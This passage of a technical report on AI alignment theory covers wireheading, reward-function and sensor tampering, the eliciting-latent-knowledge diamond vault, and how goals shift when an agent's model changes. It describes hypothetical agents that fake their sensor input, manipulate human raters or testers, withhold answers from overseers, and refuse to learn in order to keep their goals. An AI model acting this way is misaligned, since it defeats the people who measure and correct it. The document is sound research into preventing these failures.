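Cohen has proposed designs that violate other premises. In one, the agent and a human operator share a sealed room, and the agent cares only about the rewards it receives before the door opens, which is meant to make premise 5 false. Another design violates premise 2 with an agent that judges every plan by the worst result among the models that fit its history reasonably well, and asks a human mentor to act when all its options look bad. Holding up a card is a new kind of act, so if the agent is pessimistic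 enough, at least one of its models predicts that the act will go badly, and it never runs the test. Cohen himself prefers systems that only imitate people to any of these designs.

### What the card refutes

The card refutes the distal hypothesis only as a prediction of reward. How the agent should respond depends on whether it values reward itself or treats reward as evidence about what it values.

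If the agent's goal is to collect reward, it has learned from the card how to collect more. Its goal was always the number in the percept, as it was for Ring and Orseau's reinforcement-learning agent, so the card has not redirected it. But an agent could instead treat the reward as evidence about what the person wants. That agent learns that a card can fool the camera.

Suppose the agent considers two hypotheses about the person: that they want a good world, and that they want the signal sent. Once the agent knows that its reward comes through the camera, both hypotheses predict a reward of 1 with the card in place. The test therefore leaves the second hypothesis at its prior probability of 0.01. As Cohen and colleagues argue, no observation can refute this hypothesis, but none can support it either, so the agent's behaviour depends on the prior.

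With the same numbers, the agent has little reason to abandon its work. Letting the world go to ruin and holding up the card is worth 1 on the unlikely hypothesis and 0 on the likely one, so its expected value is 0.01, compared with 0.5 for honest work. The agent might still hold up the card while it works. That would raise its expected value if it reduced the world's value by less than about 1%, ignoring what the agent would lose by cutting off its own evidence. This is a much milder failure than the one Cohen describes, though a larger prior on the unlikely hypothesis would make it worse.

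In the interview, Cohen uses "reward" in both senses. He sometimes describes it as an observation that the agent's algorithm treats as evidence about its goal, and sometimes as whatever a reinforcement learner is supposed to maximize. His conclusion that the agent switches to the proximal hypothesis and from then on optimizes what the camera sees requires the second sense.

Another objection is that trained agents may not pursue reward in either sense. The interviewer cited Alex Turner's post arguing that reward is not the optimization target. On this view, the training process uses reward to choose between agents, as a breeder chooses between dogs, and the dogs need never learn about the breeder. Cohen replied that an agent facing new tasks has to treat some observation, such as the score in a game, as information about what to do, and that it can interfere with whatever carries that observation.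 He also doubts that anything that isn't trying to get reward could get far more of it than any person could. The first reply works for agents that receive information about their goal while they act, but not for systems that stop receiving rewards when training ends. Cohen says only that such systems will be of limited use in some contexts.

People might seem to be a counterexample, because evolution selected them for leaving descendants, yet few of them pursue that directly. Cohen points out that evolution is slow and tests traits only on real lives, so it has not yet adapted people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can test an agent on imagined situations before they arise. That is a forecast about future algorithms, and the argument depends on it only for agents whose makers select them by reward alone.

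### An agent that chooses its own evidence

Everitt and Hutter show in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that treating the reward as evidence does not by itself protect an agent from wireheading. In their model, a principal (the person or program that judges the agent) has a true utility function and observes the state $s$ of the world. The principal emits an inner reward equal to the utility of $s$, but the agent may have tampered with its sensor, so the reward $r$ that the agent receives may be distorted.

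The agent uses two sets of beliefs. $B$ covers what will happen, including which reward it will see. $C$ covers which utility function $u$ is the true one. After seeing $r$ in state $s$, the agent keeps the functions with $u(s) = r$ and discards the rest. It then scores the state by $\hat u(s,r)$, the average of $u(s)$ over the functions that remain, weighted by their probabilities. The value of an action $a$ is the average score that the agent expects under $B$:

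$$V(a) = \mathbb{E}_B\big[\hat u(s,r) \,\big|\, a\big]$$

Every remaining function assigns $s$ the utility $r$, so $\hat u(s,r)$ is $r$. The whole expression therefore equals the expected reward, and the agent ranks its actions the same way a reward maximizer would. The problem is the updating rule, which treats every reward as the state's true utility even when the agent knows that it has tampered with the sensor.

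In Everitt and Hutter's example, a chess agent can bring about a neutral result or a loss, and it can also fix its sensor at 1. It gives probability 2/3 to $u_1$, under which a loss is worth −1, and 1/3 to $u_2$, under which a loss is worth 1. A neutral result is worth 0 under both.

| Plan | Chance of seeing reward 1, by $B$ | Chance of reward 1 from an honest sensor, by $C$ | Value of the plan |
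|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral result, honest sensor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

By losing with the sensor fixed, the agent guarantees that it will receive "proof" that the principal wanted it to lose. It has steered the evidence toward the goal that is easier to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter expect the same of agents that learn goals by watching people or asking for advice. Cohen sees a similar ambiguity there, because an agent that watches people may conclude that they acted in order to have human-like actions entered into its own machine.

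Their remedy is to let the agent take an action only if $B$ and $C$ give each reward the same probability in every state the action might lead to. The last row of the table breaks this rule, since 1 differs from 1/3. The agent then chooses the neutral result, which is what the more probable principal wants.

The rule rests on a principle that Stuart Armstrong proposed, that an agent should not expect its own choice of action to shift its beliefs about the true goal. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, though seeing milk should. Tampering is like looking while holding a picture of milk before one's eyes. Under the constraint, the value of an action reduces to

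$$V(a) = \sum_{s,u} B(s \mid a)\, C(u)\, u(s),$$

in which the reward no longer appears. The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually receives. The designer never has to list which actions count as tampering, because the rule compares only the agent's own probabilities.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- **Consistency.** $B$ and $C$ must agree in every state where the sensor is honest. The designer can try to derive $C$ from $B$ in a few states that are known to be honest. In a small simulation with ten candidate utility functions and seven reward levels, two well-chosen states were enough.
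- **A permitted action.** At least one action must satisfy the rule.
- **No accidental tampering.** The sensor must stay honest unless the agent tampers deliberately. The rule removes the incentive to tamper but does not exclude every act of tampering. A sensor stuck at 0 passes the test after a neutral result, where every candidate function gives 0 anyway.
- **A single step.** The agent takes one action and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions to future work.

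In the simulation, a plain reward maximizer always chose a state in which its sensor was stuck at the highest value. The constrained agent chose only from permitted actions, which left the sensor accurate under most settings.

The ambiguity between message and referent also affects the choice of candidates for $C$. One candidate could be the function mentioned earlier that scores only the received reward. Everitt and Hutter admit that this function fits every reward the agent could see, tampered or not, so evidence cannot rule it out. They hope that it starts with too little weight to matter. They also sketch a class of functions that apply the same local score to every part of the agent's description of the world and add up the results. If the sensors take up only a small part of that description, tampering with them can change the total only slightly.

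The constraint also assumes that $B$ and $C$ are defined on the same fixed set of states. An agent that replaces its world model has to translate $C$ to the new states before it can apply the constraint, and Everitt and Hutter list ontology identification among the problems they have not solved.

### The vault and its two reporters

A person could ask the agent whether the camera shows what is really there. Christiano and colleagues' 2021 report centers on this idea, using the diamond in the SmartVault as its example. The vault's AI has a predictor that takes the camera's images so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People rate predicted videos, a second model learns their ratings, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video looks good. Some of these actions might replace the diamond with a fake. To predict the video so well, the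 predictor must represent the swap somehow.

The obvious plan is to train the reporter, which answers questions about the vault, on cases that people can judge confidently, such as those where a weak AI runs the vault and tampers only clumsily. The reporter might become the direct translator, as intended. If the predictor records what is at every position in space, the translator can check whether any position inside the vault holds the diamond. The reporter might instead become the human simulator, which answers as a person watching the predicted video would.

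| Case | Correct answer | Direct translator | Human simulator | Label people would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera honest | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Robber carries the diamond out in full view | no | no | no | no |
| Robber tampers with the camera clumsily | no | no | no | no |
| Robber tampers without leaving a trace | no | no | yes | yes |

Neither reporter makes an error on the first three rows, so a million more cases of these kinds would not separate them. Cases like the fourth row would, but people would label them wrongly. If 20 such cases slipped into a training set of 10,000, the translator would be marked wrong on all 20 and the simulator on none, so training would push toward the simulator. The reporter is in the same position as Cohen's agent before it held up the card, except that here the person who wants to know the answer cannot run the test.

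Christiano and colleagues looked for better labels before turning to the penalties on bad reporters described earlier. They began with a human operator who runs the vault, deliberately tampers with the camera and then labels the result truthfully. If the operator exploits software flaw 9, an observer who thinks to check only flaws 12, 17 and 90 will be fooled, and a reporter that imitates the observer will give wrong answers in training. But a reporter that reasons from the video as well as anyone could with human concepts would check all the flaws and make no such error. It would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

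AI assistants could help people learn that physics, but training a network to predict something may take far fewer resources than training one that can also explain it. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, with a system that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. People might then skip the explanation and use a technique called imitative generalization to adopt whatever model of the world predicts best. In the worst case, that model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and people who use it can label only the images.

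So the search for better training answers raises the problem of ontology change again. A person or agent with the new model still has to identify which part of it represents the diamond. Christiano and colleagues were unsure whether this problem accounted for 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

### Attempts since 2021

Christiano and colleagues offered prizes for proposals, and one group of entries, listed among the honorable mentions in Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, uses pairs of worlds. In one world the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that it shows the same images. The human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so the designer can reward reporters whose answers differ. This selects against the human simulator even if nobody knows which world is which. But it does not guarantee the right answers, since a reporter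 could also earn the reward by responding to some other difference between the worlds, such as the state of the camera's software.

The Center next stopped using the reporter's answers. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes an attempt to tell directly whether each of the model's predictions is based on the diamond staying or on someone tampering with the cameras. The test for gliders, which checks whether the usual reason for a pattern explains a new case, comes from this research.

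Work on language models offers some evidence that they have the relevant knowledge. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites findings that models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that simple directions in a network's internal activity track whether a statement is true, even when nobody has labelled the statements. Its method trains a model under many levels of oversight and tells it each time which level applies. In use, the model is told to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. But every evaluator in training had limits, so the model could take "ideal" to mean an evaluator who sees the world as it is or one who merely has more cameras, and the training data fit both.

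Researchers also need models that are known to hide something, so that they can check whether a method brings it out. Finke (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, trained models to find flaws in computer code but withhold them when the overseer seems not to know the answer. Finke wants such a model to keep its skill and resist attempts to extract the answer, and reports that the strongest one resists much better than earlier models did. A human simulator answers a different question from the one people think they are asking, rather than withholding answers as Finke trained these models to do, so a method that exposes these models may not expose a human simulator.

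Theoretical work has moved toward establishing limits. Friedl and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem, but also a positive result for a favourable case. An agent is truthful if its answers are correct, and honest if it gives the answer it considers most probable. If an agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer, the honest answers are exactly the truthful ones, so an evaluator who can check the truth can reward honesty by rewarding truth. This can still work when the evaluator makes random errors, unlike the learnable mistakes in the impossibility theorem.

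Economists' methods for drawing out private information don't carry over to the vault, whose owner wants an honest answer about a diamond that nobody will check. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, each bidder does best by bidding what the object is worth to them. This works because the auctioneer really hands over the object. Similarly, a forecaster paid for accuracy has a reason to report honest probabilities, but only if somebody later observes the outcome.

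## Goals defined on the agent's own model

The vault's owner has to ask what the agent's model contains. A designer could avoid this by having the agent apply its goal directly to the model, so that it scores rooms rather than pictures of rooms. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) develops this idea for agents that have to learn their model as they go.

He took the idea from his own motives. When he can't see or hear his dogs, he concludes that they are resting in the kitchen and judges them reasonably happy, using a mental model he built from earlier observations. When he watches a film, he uses what he sees to update his picture of a make-believe world, not his picture of the real one.

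### From percepts to hidden states

Hibbard computes utility in two steps. The agent first picks one program $q_0$ as its model of the environment, the one that best explains its history $h$:

$$q_0 = \operatorname*{argmax}_{q}\; P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Here $P(h \mid q)$ is the probability that program $q$ produces the observations in $h$, given the agent's actions, and the prior $\rho(q)$ halves with each extra bit of program. Suppose a biased program outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. It produces the observations 1, 0, 1 with probability $0.8 \times 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.128$. A program that tosses a fair coin produces them with probability 0.125, so it has the higher posterior probability if it is at least one bit shorter. After 100 observations, 80 of them 1, the biased program is more than 200 million times as likely to have produced them, which far outweighs the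 factor of two from one bit of length.

The model has hidden states as well as observations, and the same observations may be compatible with many sequences of hidden states. The agent therefore averages over them:

$$u(h) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid h, q_0)\; u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

In this formula $z$ runs over the possible histories of hidden states, and $u_{q_0}(h,z)$ is the utility of $h$ if the hidden states were $z$. Suppose the diamond agent's camera shows a stone, but a gloved hand came near the lens a minute ago. The model gives probability 0.3 to the histories in which the stone is still there and 0.7 to those in which a photograph covers the lens. If a stone in place is worth 1 and a missing stone is worth 0, $h$ has utility 0.3. An agent that scored the image would give $h$ utility 1.

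The designer has to write $u_{q_0}$ before the agent has learned $q_0$. This is easy in chess, because the designer can program the model in advance. It is impossible if the designer knows nothing about the environment, though Hibbard points out that nobody could choose a sensible function of percepts in that case either. The physical world is an intermediate case, because the designer knows that it contains people, businesses and crops, and can write a binding specification for them. For "John Smith is healthy", the specification might include a name, an address, photographs and recordings, which an algorithm compares with the structures in the learned model. Hibbard assumes that the agent has this algorithm but does not describe it.

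The agent uses a training utility function that makes it explore for its first $M$ steps, then switches to the model-based one. In many real settings, Hibbard suggests mixing the two so that the agent keeps learning.

### Why the agent keeps looking

Hibbard tests the idea on two toy environments with a delusion box. In one, the environment holds a value $s$, true or false, for four steps and then draws a new one at random. The agent observes $s$ unless it sets an action variable $b$ to true, which switches on the box and shows the agent a value $c$ that it chooses. Another action variable, $a$, works as a bet. The agent scores 1 if its bet from the previous step equals "the environment variable that is observed", and 0 otherwise.

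During training the agent can find out that $s$ exists. It switches on the box for a step or two, which changes what it observes, and when it switches the box off, it observes the old value again. Something other than the observation must have stored that value, so the learned model contains a variable for it, and the specification matches this variable.

An agent that watches $s$ wins its bet on three steps out of four and has to guess on the fourth, when a new value arrives. Its average score is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it leaves the box on for good, it loses track of $s$ and wins half its bets, for an average score of 0.5. Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner would have left the box on, because its score depended on the observation itself.

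The baseline is using the box all the time. One look just after each new draw is enough to win the next three bets, so the agent could use the box on the other three steps and still score 0.875. It has no reason to either use or avoid the box on those steps.

In Hibbard's other environment, the hidden variables step through a fixed cycle, with a 1% chance of a slip at each step. The agent bets on a variable that it never observes, inferring its value from two variables that it can observe. If it looks at every step, it can always infer the answer. Under the example's rules, its bet is right about 96% of the time after seven steps inside the box and about 72% after 70 steps. The score falls toward 0.5 as slips accumulate, so the agent leaves the box off.

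Hibbard generalizes from this that an agent maximizing a model-based utility has to keep observing to sharpen its estimates of the hidden variables. That holds when the agent scores by matching a bet to a hidden value, but if its goal is about a diamond, watching helps only when the agent can act on what it sees. Suppose a thief takes the stone with probability 0.1. If the agent can do nothing about a theft, its expected utility is 0.9 whether it watches or not. If it can get the stone back half the time when it notices the loss, watching raises the figure to 0.95. An agent that could not act might go blind without lowering its expected utility, but even then a photograph over the lens would not raise its score, because the model it scores with includes the photograph.

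Hibbard also notes that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so its utility function places no value on further observations. This is harmless if the model is accurate, but an agent that wrongly took its world to be deterministic would stop checking for the thief.

He also states that he shows by examples that agents can avoid self-delusion, but does not prove it for any broad class of agents. Even for his own agents, he argues only that they are overwhelmingly likely to learn the right model. The random slips might happen to line up with the agent's bets, and the agent would then learn a model in which its bets influence the hidden variable.

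### When the specification matches the box

Hibbard notes that the binding between a specification and the model may change as the agent learns. He discusses specifications that match nothing and those that match several things. A specification can also match exactly one thing that is not the intended one.

This report adds the following extension to his four-step example. Suppose the agent discovers that the box occasionally jams and goes on showing its last output. The old model cannot explain this because it has no variable in which the box could store anything. The agent adopts a longer model with a new environment variable $x$, the box's output, which copies $s$ when the box is off and $c$ when it is on. In this model, the agent's observation is always a copy of $x$. The new model is more accurate than the old one and describes the box correctly.

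The agent then looks for "the environment variable that is observed". Only $s$ fitted that description in the old model, but $x$ fits it better in the new one, because $x$ reaches the agent at every step and $s$ reaches it only while the box is off. The agent can control $x$ completely, so it switches on the box, keeps both $a$ and $c$ true, and wins every bet. A jam does no harm, because the last output was also true.

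| Plan (ignoring rare jams) | Score if the specification means $s$ | Score if it means $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Watch $s$ and bet on it | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Leave the box on and bet on its output | 0.5 | 1 |

A cautious designer might have the agent split its probability between the two readings. If $\beta$ is the probability of $x$, the box is worth $\beta + 0.5(1-\beta)$, which exceeds 0.875 when $\beta$ is above 0.75. The agent would then give up the world for the box only if it were fairly confident in the new reading, but nothing in the specification keeps its confidence below that threshold.

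The same kind of discovery would instead make the specification in Hibbard's seven-step environment, "the environment variable that is not observed", ambiguous. Once the model contains a separate output for the box, all three of the original variables are hidden behind it, so all three match the specification. This failure would be visible, whereas the four-step agent still gets a perfect score when it fails.

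Hibbard proves that an agent of his kind will not rewrite its own utility function. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The theorem does not protect the four-step agent, because its utility function keeps the same wording while its model changes, and the search for a match then returns something new. Hibbard explains that the theorem leaves the model out because an agent cannot use its present model to judge a more accurate one in advance, so it has to learn the better model by looking back over its history.

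The specification could have identified $s$ by its behavior, as the value that comes back when the agent stops choosing its own observations. This description picks out $s$ in both models, but to write it, the designer must know beforehand how the box's output differs from what the box hides.

### The agent's own record

Everitt and Hutter note in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* that because the agent evaluates its own utility function, the function typically takes the agent's internal representation of the state as its input. The diamond agent's goal is about a stone, but the agent can compute only with an entry in its model. Redirection can therefore target that entry as well as the camera signal.

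Suppose there is no diamond yet, and an agent can either try to make one, which works with probability 0.6, or write "diamond present" into its record. The agent could rank these plans by what its record will contain afterwards or by what its present model predicts about the world.

| Plan | Ranked by the future record | Ranked by the predicted world |
|---|---|---|
| Try to make a diamond | 0.6 | 0.6 |
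| Edit the record | 1 | 0 |

Both agents use the same model and expect the edit to result in a false record and no diamond. They differ only in whether they score the record or the diamond. As long as nobody can edit the record, they behave identically.

The agent that scores the world also has a reason to keep its record accurate. If a second attempt is possible, an accurate record lets the agent notice a failure and try again, which raises its probability of success from 0.6 to $1 - 0.4^2 = 0.84$. If it recorded a success in advance, it would stop after the first attempt.

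Hibbard's formula describes an agent that scores the world, provided that $h$ is what really happened. His framework places the agent's implementation outside the environment, so no action can change the history. A physical agent, however, stores its history in memory. If it scores a plan by the history its memory would hold afterwards, the same formula describes an agent that scores its own record of events. Hibbard also thinks it would be useful for the agent's model to include the agent's own implementation, so that it could judge the effects of more computing power or better sensors. That seems right for planning, but the model would then also include the record, and a loose specification of the goal could match it.

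Demski and Garrabrant describe a design in which an agent can deceive itself without any new model. One part of the agent only tries to form accurate beliefs, and a second part pursues the goal, using those beliefs to track how well the agent is doing. If the second part becomes much more capable than the first, it may try to fool the first. They concede that real agents do not divide so neatly into parts with separate goals. They see a general pattern here and in related cases: "Anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked."

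Daniel Dewey's observation-utility agent offers a partial defence because it scores every plan with its present utility function, and so sees no benefit in rewriting that function. This solves what Demski's *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) calls the easy problem of wireheading. The design extends the principle of scoring the world instead of the record to the utility function itself.

The hard problem remains when the agent has to learn what a person wants, because it can manipulate the person too. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking the drug. An observation-utility agent that aims to satisfy people might hand it out, since their new wishes are easier to satisfy. In his 2021 commentary on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski distinguishes the easy problem, in which the AI might wirehead itself, from the hard one, in which it might wirehead us.

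### Tampering with the reward function's input

An agent that protects its utility function may still feed it false information. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call this reward-function input tampering and treat Ring and Orseau's delusion box as an instance of it. They define it as pushing the relationship between the task-relevant features of the world and the reward function's observations outside the range the designer intended. Some variation in this relationship is normal, as when the agent turns its head and a stone leaves the picture.

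The restriction to features that matter for the task exists because a camera with a photograph taped over it still shows whatever is in front of it. Its relationship to the whole state of the room is therefore unchanged, and only its relationship to the diamond has broken.

In their example, an agent on a small grid should push diamonds into a goal area. It sees only four tiles at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest observation of the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, the agent can tape a picture of a diamond to part of its lens, and the picture stays there as the agent moves. To earn the most reward, it covers all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then goes to look at the goal area.

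Everitt and colleagues analyze such cases with diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. An agent has an instrumental goal to bring about an event if it can cause the event and the event raises its reward. In the grid, arrows lead from an action to the condition of the lens, then to the observation, and then to the reward, so tampering may be an instrumental goal, though the diagram cannot prove that it is. If no such path exists, the agent cannot have the goal.

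Everitt and colleagues add that an agent has less motive to tamper with the reward function's camera when it relies on the same camera for its own planning. Giving the reward function a separate camera removes this deterrent.

One remedy is to let the reward depend on the whole history of actions and observations. The history shows whether the agent stepped on the tile with the fake diamonds, which the latest observation does not. If some fixed policy reliably completes the task, there is a reward function that rewards the agent only while it follows that policy. In the grid, this function would reward the agent for taking one step up, walking right and stopping. Everitt and colleagues admit that this is of little practical use, since anyone who knew the policy could program it directly.

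Their other remedy generalizes Hibbard's proposal. The reward function receives the agent's belief state, which may be a probability distribution over hidden states or the internal state of a neural network, and the observations serve only to keep the beliefs accurate. The diamond agent's beliefs would include the photograph, so the reward function would have no reason to pay for it. The remedy depends on several conditions:

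- **Fixed reward function, private model.** The reward function stays the same, and the agent's predictive model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Their parallel case is an agent whose reward function others can see, which may want to change it in order to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **Correct reading.** The reward function must interpret the belief states accurately. Otherwise the agent can earn reward by getting into a state that the function misreads.
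- **Informative observations.** A belief state contains no more information than the history behind it, so some observations must reveal whether the agent is completing the task. The grid meets this condition, because the agent starts with a clear lens and can clear it again.

This analysis explains more precisely than Hibbard's examples why the method works, and it covers a wider range of agents. But it addresses only motives to tamper. Everitt and colleagues leave open how to specify a good reward function, and in a belief-based design much of that difficulty shifts to meeting the condition about correct reading.

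### Training a goal on the model's states

A designer might try to satisfy that condition by training a classifier on examples. In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski gives the example of a system that should learn to build bridges. If the classifier takes observations as input, an observation-utility agent has an incentive to play a video of bridge-building in front of its camera. The designer can add a counterexample with a television set, but can't foresee every trick, especially if the rest of the system keeps learning while the classifier stays fixed.

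Demski then considers a system that learns a model of the world purely by predicting, while a separate classifier learns to recognize bridge-building from the model's states. This works much better against new tricks. A plan to play a video does not involve a physical bridge, which the classifier has learned to detect, so it would plausibly reject the plan even if no training example resembled it. He calls this approach model-utility learning. It also offers an answer to ontological crises, because when the model changes, the system retrains the classifier on the original examples using the new model's states.

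His objection is that people had to label those examples. The labels also fit the hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "being one of the recorded situations that people labelled as bridge-building". This hypothesis always fits at least as well as the intended one, and it fits better if people made mistakes, just as wrong labels favoured the human simulator in the vault. Negative examples can't rule it out, because that would take an example that people labelled both positive and negative.

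A crude model may contain bridges but no cameras, recordings or people who label them, so the rival hypothesis has nothing to refer to. If a finer model contains all of these, retraining the classifier on it makes the rival hypothesis available, and the old examples provide no evidence against it.

A reader asked whether this was just overfitting, like a system that learns piano in a green room and decides that playing the piano requires green walls. The cases are similar, but a designer could fix the piano case by repainting the room, whereas every training example for the bridge passes through the labelling process, so no choice of examples can vary that process. Demski therefore suggests that people judge hypotheses as well as examples. They could classify made-up cases, including worlds in which bridges stand and nobody labels anything. They would then need an understandable explanation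 of the agent's learned model, which he calls a Pandora's box of its own.

### Replacing the model

As long as the agent keeps the same model, these remedies give it good reasons not to deceive itself. They differ in what happens when it adopts a different model.

| Remedy | What survives a new model | What the agent or designer has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Binding specification | the wording | the search for a match, which may return the signal |
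| Scoring plans with the present utility function | the function | deciding what its terms refer to |
| Reward for a whole history | everything, since histories do not depend on the model | nothing |
| Reward for a belief state | the reward function | its reading of the beliefs |
| Classifier trained on model states | the labelled examples | the training, which may favour the labelling process |

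Of the remedies in the table, only the reward for a whole history survives the ontology change intact, for the reason de Blanc gave for observation-based goals. Unfortunately, the version with a guarantee rewards only a single known policy. A more general function would have to distinguish success from failure using the history alone, and an agent that understands the world better than the function's designer may find histories that only look like success.

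Belief-based rewards fare worst because, as Everitt and colleagues themselves note, two models may encode the same belief differently. Suppose the first entry of the belief state is the probability that the diamond is on the pedestal, so 90% confidence appears as (0.9, 0.1), and the reward function returns the first entry. If a new model lists "no diamond" first, it encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and the reward drops from 0.9 to 0.1 although nothing in the room has changed. The agent can now raise its reward by making sure the diamond is gone, most simply by throwing it away.

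Two designs differ in how the agent treats changes to its model when it plans. If the agent takes into account that its future self will act on a different model, it may have an instrumental goal to keep the present one, and it would then protect its goal by refusing to learn. It could also accept the new model together with a matching change to the reward function, but finding that change is the translation problem that de Blanc's $\phi$ was meant to solve. If the agent plans as though its present model will always be in charge, it has no motive to influence later models, so its designer can improve the model freely. However, the reward function will still evaluate the new beliefs incorrectly.

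Swapping two entries back is easy because the old and new beliefs match one to one. The problem is harder when the new model has states with no counterpart in the old one. The designer might keep the old model running alongside the new one, so that the new model predicts percepts, the old model turns them into beliefs, and the reward function is computed from those beliefs. A forgery that only the new model can represent would then pass for a diamond again, because this is the indirect map described earlier.

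In his commentary on *The Pointers Problem*, Demski suggests that an AI's estimate of a variable people care about should track the variable's true value, as judged by people's own beliefs about what good tracking is. This standard does not refer to the AI's model. His example is an AI that should help people get rid of depression. People treat depression as one hidden condition, but the AI's finer model has no variable for it, only a cluster of symptoms that reinforce one another. The AI must not conclude that its task is to convince people that depression is cured. Someone may come to trust an expert psychiatrist's diagnosis above their own, and could come to trust an AI's in the same way.

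The standard must not be agreement between the AI's estimate and the person's, because the AI could achieve that by fooling the person. Because the standard is stated in terms of the person's beliefs, it still applies when the AI changes its model. But it depends on people noticing when an estimate has stopped tracking the thing they care about. Demski allows that no good translation may exist, in which case he would like the AI to fail gracefully rather than settle for the best available match.

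## Telling a discovery about the valued thing from a change of subject

Chemists found that diamond is carbon in a certain lattice. An agent that guards a diamond can accept this discovery about the stone and go on guarding it. If the agent concludes that its diamond is a certain camera signal, it has changed the subject from the stone to the signal. The difference is easy to see in this case but hard to state as a rule that an agent could apply.

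### What redirection is

Suppose the agent's new model contains a variable $x$ for the state of the pedestal and a variable $y$ for the camera signal or the agent's own record. The old utility function $U$ scored only the stone, and the translation map $\phi$ turns it into a function $U'$ on the new model. The rebinding is a redirection if it meets three conditions:

1. Before the change, the goal term referred to something outside the agent's percepts and internal states.
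2. After the change, the signal or record affects the score even when the outside thing stays the same. In symbols, $U'(x,y) \neq U'(x,y')$ for some $x$ and some $y \neq y'$.
3. The translation alone produces this effect. The agent has not altered $U$, and its new model is correct about both $x$ and $y$.

In the earlier example with two old states and three new ones, the agent that classed a picture as a diamond meets all of them. An empty pedestal scored 1 with a picture in front of the lens and 0 without one. If the translation had scored the picture 0.3, that would also have been a redirection, though a weaker one.

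Several other failures can produce the same behaviour.

| Failure | What the diamond agent does | What is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | mistakes a photograph for the stone and stops guarding | a belief |
| Badly chosen proxy | collects "five images in a row", as its designer wrote | the goal, from the start |
| Reward-function tampering | edits its program so that every room scores 1 | the function, which the agent changed |
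| Deliberate change of goals | adopts a goal about rubies | possibly nothing |
| Redirection | tapes up a photograph, knowing what it is, and scores it as the diamond | what "diamond" refers to |

Removing the photograph distinguishes an error from a redirection. The mistaken agent goes to look for the stone, while the redirected agent learns nothing new and puts the photograph back. A designer can detect reward-function tampering by comparing the program before and after, but this comparison would miss a redirection because the text of the utility function stays the same. An agent that switches to valuing rubies does not treat rubies as what it meant by diamonds, so its change of goals involves no claim that could be false.

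Everitt and colleagues define reward-function tampering by the conditions under which the designer expects the implemented function to match the intended one. An agent tampers if it influences the function by breaking one of these conditions. In one of their grids, two tiles switch the rewards for rocks and diamonds between −1 and +1. The program mistakenly rewards rocks at first, and visiting a user corrects it. An agent that maximizes observed reward sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. They note that the rules of the grid alone do not show that this is tampering, because someone first has to interpret the two tiles as the reward function.

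Redirection needs a similar interpretation. The first condition assumes a fact about what the old goal term referred to, and the agent's program may not contain that fact.

### Definitions of wireheading

*Defining AI wireheading*, a post by Stuart Armstrong, considers an AI that receives reward for raising air pressure. The AI could rewrite its reward counter, threaten the people who set the reward, set every barometer to a high reading, or build a small dome around each barometer and pump in air. Armstrong counts all of these as wireheading. But if the AI fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, he calls that misalignment rather than wireheading, because the AI has really changed the atmosphere.

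On his definition, an agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow measurement channel instead of moving toward a goal $G$ that the channel was meant to measure but no longer measures. "Narrow" means much smaller than what the channel measures. The boundary is vague, since the domes could grow and merge until one covered the planet. A commenter replied that no reasonably simple goal would make medium-sized domes the best plan, so the intermediate cases might rarely occur.

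Whether an agent is wireheading depends on someone's goal. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, imagines an AI that earns reward whenever a human tester presses a button, and that tricks the tester into pressing it. If the tester is there to judge the AI, this is wireheading. If the tester is a meddlesome inspector whom the developers want to satisfy and send away, the same trick does what they wanted. A redirected agent is not wireheading by its present goal, which is the signal. But its earlier goal was about the stone, and that goal can serve as the standard even if nobody else is judging.

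In a comment on Armstrong's definition, Tom Everitt suggested replacing the word "wireheading" with finer categories. He uses "reward hacking" for any gap between observed and true reward, and divides it into gaming, which exploits a flaw in the process that computes reward, and tampering, which modifies that process. He reads Armstrong's definition as tampering with the measurement of the goal. Africa and Ting use a similar definition, in which the agent manipulates the measurement process instead of working on the task. *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019) classifies opportunities for wireheading by how far the agent is part of its environment, starting from AIXI, which is wholly separate from it.

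In an earlier scheme, Everitt and Hutter (2018, *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*) ask whether the designer could have specified each function in the system wrongly, whether something could mislead it, and whether the agent could modify it. A redirected utility function would count as misled. They set aside a related problem, in which the agent's idea of an observation or an action differs from its designer's, but warn that it could cause subtle errors.

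These schemes mostly classify what an agent does to its reward process, whereas redirection happens before the agent does anything. A redirected agent may never wirehead. For example, if guarding the stone succeeds 90% of the time and a photograph stays up only 80% of the time, the agent keeps guarding the stone, and nobody sees that its goal has changed.

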